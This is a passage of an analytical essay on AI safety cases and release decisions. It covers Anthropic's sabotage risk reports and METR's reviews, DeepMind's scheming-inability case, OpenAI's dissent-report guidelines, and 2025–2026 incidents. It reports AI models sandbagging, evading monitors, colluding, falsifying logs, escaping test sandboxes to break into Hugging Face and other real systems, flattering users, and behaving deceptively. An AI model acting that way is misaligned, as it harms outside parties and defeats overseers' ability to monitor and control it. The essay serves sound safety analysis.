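2. Sabotage particular safety projects, for example by tampering with results.
3. Hide weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to use.
4. Poison the data that Anthropic will use to train future models.
5. Leak company secrets in order to harm Anthropic.
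6. Steal its own weights and operate outside the company.
7. Keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
8. Sabotage research at another large AI developer.
9. Distort decisions in a major government.

For each pathway, the report assesses what the model can do, what it seems inclined to do, and whether Anthropic would notice and respond in time. Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks meant to harm the company, but it considered them the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

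### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, cannot reliably cover its tracks on such tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The first claim was easy to believe in 2025 because Opus 4 still made occasional mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and sometimes tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.

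Three tests support the second claim. In one, Opus 4 had to complete a harmless main task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easier to catch than an older model. In another, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose without a monitor noticing. Mostly, either its sabotage was obvious often enough for the monitor to catch it, or its work was too good to count as sabotage.

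In the last test, Opus 4 had to decide how often to misbehave when a monitor checked only some of its work. For example, a monitor that checks one task in ten and recognises all the sabotage it sees has an 88% chance of catching a model that sabotages 20 tasks, but only a 10% chance of catching one that sabotages a single task. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the versions closest to real use, but was somewhat competent when it could easily tell which work the monitor would see. Anthropic concluded that its evidence gave strong reassurance about long, secret plans and less about one-off actions.

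The report acknowledges that Anthropic was not highly confident it had drawn out Opus 4's full ability in these tests. All three tests monitored the model's written reasoning in some form, but training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. The team also could not agree on a numerical estimate of the risk. It expected that a model might fairly soon be able to deliberately subvert many of the tests and safeguards.

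The argument was already going out of date when Anthropic published it. It covered Opus 4.1, a close successor, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. During the later stages of the outside review, both newer models had shown signs of recognising tests.

### What reviewers changed in the first report

Anthropic asked for two reviews. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team checked the facts and did some of its own analysis. The team disagreed with parts of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR, which has no financial relationship with Anthropic, read the unredacted report, saw unpublished test data and interviewed key employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also accepts that conclusion.

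METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might not need to write down a simple thought such as "this is a test", even if it cannot plan a complicated sabotage without writing the plan down. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals almost by instinct, without the tests making this obvious. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models, and did not think it led to a significant risk.

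Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be unreliable, because people would then trust it with less. METR rejected this argument too, replying that a model might accept less trust for a while to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving, or to wait for a better opportunity. This seems right, since a model that loses some access now by pretending to be weak may face weaker safeguards later.

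An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, some of them new. Three are significant, but none is serious enough to overturn the conclusion. At METR's request, Anthropic explained more about the evidence it had withheld from the public. METR judged the redactions reasonable, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of important assumptions, so readers have to rely on METR's assessment of those answers.

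METR also wanted the report to identify which pieces of evidence were critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if they turned out differently. This remaining issue matters for any release decision. A safety case that identifies its critical evidence contains failure criteria, and without them a lab can respond to each piece of bad news by relying more on the rest of the evidence.

Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews but published the report with some disagreements unresolved.

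METR accepted that low risk on all nine pathways meant low risk of sabotage overall. Its agreement would be more convincing if it had written its own list of pathways before seeing Anthropic's, because the hospital teams' lists of failures overlapped so little.

### What Anthropic learned by writing it

Bowman's talk provides the best evidence that the exercise found a real problem. Nobody had been tracking a weakness in file permissions that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine pathways. The team also realised that a neglected method for studying the inside of models could make part of the argument much stronger.

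The team made these discoveries by spending months asking practical questions, such as who would see the model do something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly that person would respond. This required talking to hundreds of people. An STPA team asks similar questions about late or missing commands, so Anthropic might have found the file permissions without writing a 60-page argument. But the argument gave people a reason to ask and showed them which answers mattered most.

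Anthropic had earlier written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models. According to Bowman, writing one for a real model also changed the team's focus dramatically, because they had to describe the security and monitoring that actually existed. Larkfield would likewise learn more from finding out who reads Joist's alerts tonight than from describing an ideal alert system.

### Anthropic's later risk reports

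In November 2025 Anthropic committed to writing a risk report for every future model that advances the frontier. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly after the model's launch. METR (2026) reviewed that version and a revised one from 3 March. According to METR's March 2026 review of the revision, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages that were withheld from the public.

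According to the newsletter savvymonk, METR broadly agreed that the risk was still very low, but it worried that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave differently in them. It also knew of some misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. Nobody had tested the monitoring system end to end, and Anthropic had almost no sabotage monitoring for outside customers.

METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report from the same month. One section, on the risk of catastrophe if Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development, relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated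 answers to such surveys. METR (2026) reached the same verdict in its review of the original text and in a second review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR's verdict suggests that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic sends it. The verdict does not mean that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because an unsupported conclusion can still be true. But an unsupported claim of safety gives a release committee reason to ask for better evidence before going ahead.

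In the report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it saw "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least the alignment failures it had identified. That is encouraging for later models, but it is not evidence that the current model is safe while those failures remain.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models above "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It added that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic was right to be more cautious. But if the incidents justified a higher rating than the written argument supported, the argument was probably missing something, and Anthropic should have been able to say which of its claims the incidents had weakened.

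The August report also contains a review by a copy of the Claude model Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave access to internal chat channels, documents and code. A model can read far more of this material than a visiting reviewer can, and may notice contradictions that people miss. But if Mythos 5 is misaligned, its review could be misleading. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

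### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a narrower safety case in 2025. It claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can (stealth), and also to have a basic understanding of what it is and where it is running (situational awareness).
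2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. The evidence for the second step comes from tests on tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method of searching for defeaters. Following Leveson, they also tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, in order to counter confirmation bias in the safety case.

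They praised the case for stating its structure and several of its own defeaters more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. But it left basic questions unanswered:

| Question | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Which decision does the case support? | DeepMind may have used it to decide on deployment, or only written it as research |
| How bad is "severe harm"? | No definition. The reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident |
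| What exactly is the system? | Possibly the language model alone, possibly also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Who will use it? | "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| When does the case expire? | No list of behaviour that would make it invalid, although DeepMind is trying to improve some of the same abilities |

Barrett and colleagues also dispute the first step of the argument, in which DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. They cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required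 only access to an important system and a failure of the normal checks, without any stealth.

CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to DeepMind's assumption, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its losses fall short of the reviewers' own limit of $1 billion. Both incidents were mistakes, so nobody had to hide an intention. A scheming model would have to, but perhaps only until one harmful change got through. DeepMind's assumption fits a long campaign of sabotage better than a single bad update.

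On the second step, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The stealth and situational awareness tests can also fail for the same reason, because a model that deliberately does badly on one set will probably do so on the other. If the results leave a 20% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20% chance that it has enough situational awareness, the chance that it has both is 4% if the two are independent, but could be close to 20% if they are not. Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for not proving that the model hadn't deliberately done badly. Nobody can yet prove this for a capable model, so it would be fairer to ask how much the possibility should lower confidence.

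### What DeepMind's reviewers could not see

The reviewers worked almost entirely from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers saw no diagram of the system or its surroundings, no full hazard analysis and no explanation of why DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable. They could not tell whether DeepMind had this material but left it out of the paper, so some of the gaps they found may not exist in DeepMind's safety work.

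To fill one of the gaps, they made their own list of ways the model could cause harm. Some of these pathways involved no scheming. For example, staff could rely too much on an unreliable model and gradually weaken the company's defences. They recommend that reviewers always make such a list before comparing it with the developer's. Doing so would also resolve the doubt about METR's agreement with Anthropic's nine pathways.

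Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the paper's conclusion that Assurance 2.0 worked well is not independent. Some of the faults it lists concern rules of notation. For example, the reviewers object to the form of DeepMind's claim that the model lacks one ability or the other, although such a claim can be logical. The missing definitions are more serious, because a committee can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without knowing how much harm counts as severe or how many people will use the model.

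DeepMind had acknowledged several defeaters itself and argued that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The exchange ended after one round, so nobody tested whether DeepMind could repair the argument. Barrett and colleagues consider the gaps typical of the whole field and thank DeepMind for publishing a safety case they could criticise.

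### OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about reinforcement learning. It wrote that structured safety documents should be required before any such training of a frontier model continues. A safety case written just before release may come too late, because a dangerous model can do damage during training, as OpenAI had learned that month.

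According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report on the guidelines, the document should cover three things:

- Alignment: how staff check the training data and fix practice tasks that a model can pass by cheating.
- Containment: how several layers of security keep the model in its isolated environment, and how testers keep attacking them.
- Monitoring: how a system catches known kinds of misbehaviour, and how quickly someone must respond to an urgent alert. If nobody does, the training stops automatically.

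A team member other than the author then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to answer the report. The documents go to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.

Larkfield's safety case for overnight jobs might claim that Joist cannot reach the backups. A colleague could write in the dissent report that a customer's files may contain the backup password, and estimate that this is true for one customer in 50, or about 40 of 2,000 customers. The team could then search for passwords before each job or move the backups. If the team only repeated that Joist had passed 3,000 test jobs, the head of safety could stop the launch.

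The required answer and the vetoes may partly make up for the weakness that Nemeth found in assigned critics, because the training team cannot acknowledge a criticism and then ignore it.

Individual vetoes are stronger than a vote because one worried leader can stop the run. They don't help if everyone shares the same mistaken assumption, as the three organisations responsible for the Nimrod's safety case did. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders in charge of a run should be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also give them a reason to understate incidents, so OpenAI would need to reward people who report problems as well as those who have none.

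The guidelines address one of Barrett and colleagues' criticisms of DeepMind. Under the guidelines, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw. Auditors and internal oversight bodies should get enough access to check the argument, and the results of investigations into serious incidents should be published.

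### Which of OpenAI's rules are in force

By the time of its November account, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and reviews between research, staff use and release. The September guidelines were less settled:

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reviews before staff use and before release | In force by 18 November |
| Training without internet access, with an automatic stop if the model gets through | In force by 18 November |
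| Dissent reports, replies and individual vetoes | OpenAI was putting them into practice in September and expected to revise them |
| A framework that turns the guidelines into fixed rules | In preparation in September |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | A long-term aim |

A review between stages doesn't have to use a dissent report, so outsiders can't assume that every release now goes through the full September procedure. A veto also has little effect unless someone uses it or plausibly could. There is some evidence that OpenAI's overseers intervene. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. It is unclear from the testimony whether a structured argument led to either request.

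Staff must also feel safe enough to write an honest dissent report. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they followed the company's norms in their contacts with outside experts. They also warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. The letter gives only their side. Whatever the real reason for the firings, if colleagues believe the researchers were fired for normal safety work, the next person to write a dissent report may leave out the strongest objection.

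### When a model recognises the tests

Anthropic and DeepMind relied heavily on how a model behaved in tests. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and its tests catch 90% of dangerous models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose half of all dangerous models would recognise the tests and behave well, and the tests catch 90% of the rest. Passing then lowers the chance only to about 6%, and further tests of the same kind could never lower it below about 5%.

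Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was too weak to deceive the testers. To do so, it would have had to recognise each test without writing this down, and give no sign of its motives anywhere else. This was a good argument for a model that struggled with arithmetic, but it gets weaker as models improve, and it would fail for a model like Astra, which could hide deliberate failures when testers told it to. Anthropic has also tried to make models' written reasoning more honest. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it moved away from training pressure that could teach a model to hide harmful thoughts.

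Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of the problem, because a real customer's job gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. According to savvymonk, METR was confident in Opus 4.6 partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without incident. A release committee cannot have this evidence before a public launch, but use by staff or a small group of customers can provide some of it.

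OpenAI's guidelines ask staff to track whether a model in training notices that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. The company's replay of its long-running model's failures was more realistic than a test with invented tasks, but it included only failures that somebody had noticed. OpenAI itself also judged the severity of the actions that its new safeguards missed. In one that it rated as low severity, the model looked for a missing resource on other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI found no good reason for this, and an outside reviewer might have rated it more serious.

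### When the authors want to proceed

All these safety cases come from companies that wanted to use or sell the model. The labs mainly address this conflict of interest by having other people check the argument, but reviewers with more access to information are often less independent. METR saw confidential evidence at Anthropic, with the company's permission, and could not publish all of it. DeepMind's reviewers could publish everything they knew but had much less information. OpenAI's dissent reports come from people who have good access but depend on the company for their jobs. Altman has promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which could make reviewers both independent and well informed.

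Timing is a simpler problem, and the outside reviews of the Anthropic and DeepMind documents all had it:

| Document | Model released | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report on Opus 4 | May 2025 | October 2025 |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic's section on automated research with Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | April 2026 |

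METR's most critical verdict came about three months after the model's launch. These reviews could improve the next report or add a safeguard to a model already in use, but they could not stop the original release. Anthropic's first report took six months, and the company has since shortened the delay a great deal and hopes to shorten it further. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months for one round of comments. Six people working full time could do that in just under three weeks, but that is all the time Larkfield has left before its launch. The engineers would still need time to fix what the reviewers found.

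## What was foreseen before recent AI incidents and delayed releases

The outside reviews of AI safety cases came too late to stop a release, so we can't tell from them whether warnings change release decisions. Incidents and cancelled launches are more informative, because someone had to decide whether to go ahead. For each case, it helps to know who, if anyone, warned of the failure beforehand, whether the lab had a criterion that covered it, and whether the warning changed the decision.

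### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update's launch. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy while trying out the update, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite these impressions because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it.

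OpenAI had no failure criterion for sycophancy. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no pre-launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those results mainly to track progress.

The trial with users gave false assurance. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers, and then judged it partly by whether users liked it. A flattering model would also do well in such a trial, so the trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem.

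Willison (2025), a software blogger, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to put these measurements ahead of the testers' judgment. That is fair given the outcome, but "slightly off" is a weak warning. People who try every new model must often feel something similar, and a lab that cancelled a launch each time would release very little. OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off and then built a test for it.

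A test for sycophancy might not have been enough either. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, by a writer whose team had built tests for harmful model behaviour, agrees that OpenAI should have run one, but questions what the results would have shown. Without a threshold, a mediocre score would have left OpenAI with the same choice.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the other measurements look good. The promise is an improvement, but it doesn't specify how many testers must object or how strongly. Larkfield could be more exact: "If two of our ten testers independently report the same fault, we postpone the launch until we have measured it."

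### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, could attack software. The agents worked in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they downloaded private code and saw some internal data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services.

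Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work.

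Almost everything important about the incident surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra recalls expecting that a few agents had escaped separately, exchanged few or no deliberate messages, and tried to steal the answers to their tasks. Cotra was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they researched how to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had disguised something it did.

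Cotra's task resembled a premortem, except that the failure was real. An expert who knew that the attack had happened, and had read OpenAI's first account of it, still explained it wrongly. People running a premortem before the test would probably have missed the same details.

But expecting that agents might try to leave the test environment would have been enough to prevent the break-in, even without predicting the message board. OpenAI had already seen this happen when its staff used its long-running model, which searched for an hour until it found a way around its restrictions, where older models had given up. The DataBreach.com Team's *OpenAI Models Escaped a Cyber Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of the samples in a British government cybersecurity test. On one impossible task, it set off a security alert.

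OpenAI's technical report on the incident, from August 2026, also lists signs in the test environment itself:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
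| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service that supplies software | Took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

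Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The alert on 27 June was ambiguous, and on-call staff may see many like it. The discovery on 5 July, that agents had taken over a service meant to help contain them, was much clearer. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the same kind of test two days later, but the agents found other weaknesses within a day.

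Another clue was that agents mostly discussed impossible tasks on the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely as a solved one to come up. In May, the first attempt to break out had also begun with a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. A team using HAZOP's guide words could have asked what an agent does when a task has no solution.

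### The emails to OpenAI's executives

Two employees had given a more direct warning. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, they emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures.

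The New York Times saw the messages, but the public has only the newspaper's description of them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times article.

OpenAI's own statements support the substance of the employees' warning. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had focused on staff use and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested a review system from its products on the agents' records, and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record checked. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off refusals for these tests, but an alarm that monitored the agents without intervening would not have changed their scores.

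OpenAI's capability thresholds could not fill this gap because they apply only after testing, and in this case the test itself caused the damage. OpenAI needed a criterion for stopping a test as well as one for stopping a release.

### Anthropic's tests with real targets

Anthropic made a different mistake with a similar result. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

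The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real and discounted it. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to hide it. Because their instructions were false, the models had less reason for suspicion than OpenAI's agents. Still, a human tester who found signs that a practice target belonged to a real company would be expected to stop and ask.

Anthropic had thought in detail about how its models might cause harm, but none of the nine pathways in its Opus 4 report involved a test with a real target. The omission is understandable because the report was about catastrophes. A hazard analysis of the tests would have been more useful. An STPA team asks when each command could be dangerous, and "attack this system" is dangerous whenever the system is real. The team could then have set a criterion that no hacking test starts until someone has confirmed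 that the machines cannot reach the internet.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had begun disclosing its own incidents about three weeks earlier. These were less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, but they make its argument hard to accept.

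### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI halted work several times in the months after the break-in. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model responsible. TheZvi counts OpenAI's August measures as three separate pauses: the two-week halt to some training, the restrictions on Astra and the hold on the largest training run. Counting them separately is useful because the restrictions on Astra followed from a published threshold, while the two-week halt was largely a reaction to the break-in.

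Joshua Saxe, a security specialist whom TheZvi quotes, attributed OpenAI's pause to "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest", since no company wants to train models that attack its own systems. TheZvi agrees in part but still gives OpenAI credit. The motive matters mainly for predicting what OpenAI will do next, because a company that stops only after an embarrassing break-in may not stop when the danger is still theoretical.

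OpenAI also changed its default from continuing a suspicious activity to pausing it. On 27 June, staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. A rule OpenAI introduced afterwards gives teams 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is a proper failure criterion because it specifies a trigger, a time limit and a consequence.

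On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot, and staff took hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the "kill switch" failed. After July, OpenAI had foreseen this kind of escape and decided how to respond, but it could not carry out the decision. A drill might have exposed the fault, but OpenAI had given safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework.

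OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. This is some of the best evidence that deliberately searching for failures finds real ones, because the attacks demonstrated each weakness instead of only suggesting that it might exist. The same search in June might have prevented the break-in, although the models available then were probably weaker.

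During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

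The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of tests stopping a release before the public suffered any harm. OpenAI cancelled it because the model behaved poorly, whereas it had set aside worries about GPT-4o's behaviour because other results looked good. It is unclear from the news reports what the standard was, whether OpenAI had fixed it before the tests, or how far the model fell short. Stopping also cost OpenAI relatively little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and so already had a new model to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

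### Unforeseen and unheeded failures

A lab can fail because nobody thinks of a danger or because somebody does and the lab carries on anyway. The cases include both:

| Case | Who named the danger beforehand | Criterion that covered it | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Staff had discussed sycophancy, and testers felt that something was off | None | OpenAI launched anyway |
| Hugging Face | Two employees warned about monitoring, and other staff saw early escapes | None that stopped the tests | OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed |
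| Anthropic's tests | Unclear | Unclear | The tests went ahead |
| Restrictions on Astra | OpenAI, in its framework | Critical threshold for cybersecurity | OpenAI paused some work and added safeguards |
| September escape | OpenAI, after the July incident | Pause unless the alert is false | OpenAI stopped the job, but hours late |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's staff, through alignment tests | An internal standard | OpenAI shelved the model |

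Premortems, HAZOP and outside reviewers can help with dangers that nobody has considered, but they do much less when the lab already knows about the danger. If OpenAI had held a premortem in June 2026, someone might well have written "nobody was watching the tests". A premortem can draw out unspoken doubts, but two employees had already emailed executives about this problem, and an entry on a premortem list would have had no more force than their emails.

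If warnings go unheeded, the remedy is something that forces a response, such as a failure criterion or the dissent reports and vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines. In the table, warnings changed decisions only where OpenAI had a threshold, rule or standard, which fits this idea. However, all three of those cases also came after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was under pressure from the public and state prosecutors, and that pressure may have mattered more than the rules. OpenAI may also write rules mainly for dangers it already intends to take seriously.

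Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate, but it had heard that monitoring was weak and had seen agents escape.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026 he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. According to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), a Reuters report on the essay carried by Tuoi Tre News, Robinson objects to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thinks advanced AI needs protections more like those in nuclear power and aviation, and that OpenAI is rushing from one launch to the next.

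OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment" and defended it in July in its account of the long-running model. It argued mainly that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. By giving a few people access and watching closely, a lab can discover failures while they are small, turn them into new tests and improve the safeguards before more people get the model. OpenAI's handling of the long-running model is a good example.

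Suppose Larkfield first offers overnight jobs to 20 of its 2,000 customers for a month, and each customer runs one job a night. At the deletion rate that the staff reports suggest, about 0.07%, those 600 jobs would have a one-in-three chance of including a wrongful deletion. Giving all 2,000 customers access for the same month would lead to about 40 wrongful deletions. The small release would therefore avoid nearly all of the early harm, but it would have a two-in-three chance of missing the problem.

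OpenAI did not always follow its own advice. It released the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days, after a small trial that could not detect the problem, and only afterwards proposed an extra round of testing with volunteers. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before OpenAI had deployed the research model to anyone, and gradual deployment can't protect outsiders from a model that escapes that early. OpenAI published its defence on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to the break-in.

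Trial and error also requires people to notice the errors. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. The agents had also been researching how to alter their own records. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, but Cotra points out that the same techniques would affect records that people read. Cotra fears that future agents will hide their actions better, so a lab may not get such a clear warning again.

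Robinson is right that a lab shouldn't rely on learning from failures that it may not notice or be able to reverse. His comparison with aviation and nuclear power is less helpful for deciding what labs should do instead, because engineers in those industries also learned much of what they know from accidents, and they understand their machines better than anyone understands a frontier model. An OpenAI spokesperson replied to Robinson that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. By October it had recent examples of doing so, though most followed a serious failure.

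### Why such cases can mislead

Cases like these become public because something went wrong or a company announced that it had held back a release. If a lab quietly fixes a fault before launch, outsiders may never hear about it. Most warnings that turn out to be wrong also stay private.

Suppose a lab's staff send executives 100 warnings in a year, and five of them are correct. The executives act on 20, including three of the correct ones. That means they act on 60% of the correct warnings and only 18% of the mistaken ones, which is far better than chance. But acting on the three correct warnings prevents incidents, so those warnings make no news, and neither do the 78 mistaken warnings that the executives ignore. Incidents follow the two correct warnings they ignore, and reporters find the emails. From outside, the lab seems to ignore every correct warning.

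The New York Times article can't show how many other warnings OpenAI's executives received, or how many they acted on. Staff may also have considered sending warnings but never did, especially after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October.

Hindsight also makes a vague warning look precise. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes complaints that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's secrets. Because they were worried about people getting in, their complaints shouldn't count as a prediction of the Hugging Face incident, in which models got out. The two emails about monitoring match that incident much more closely.

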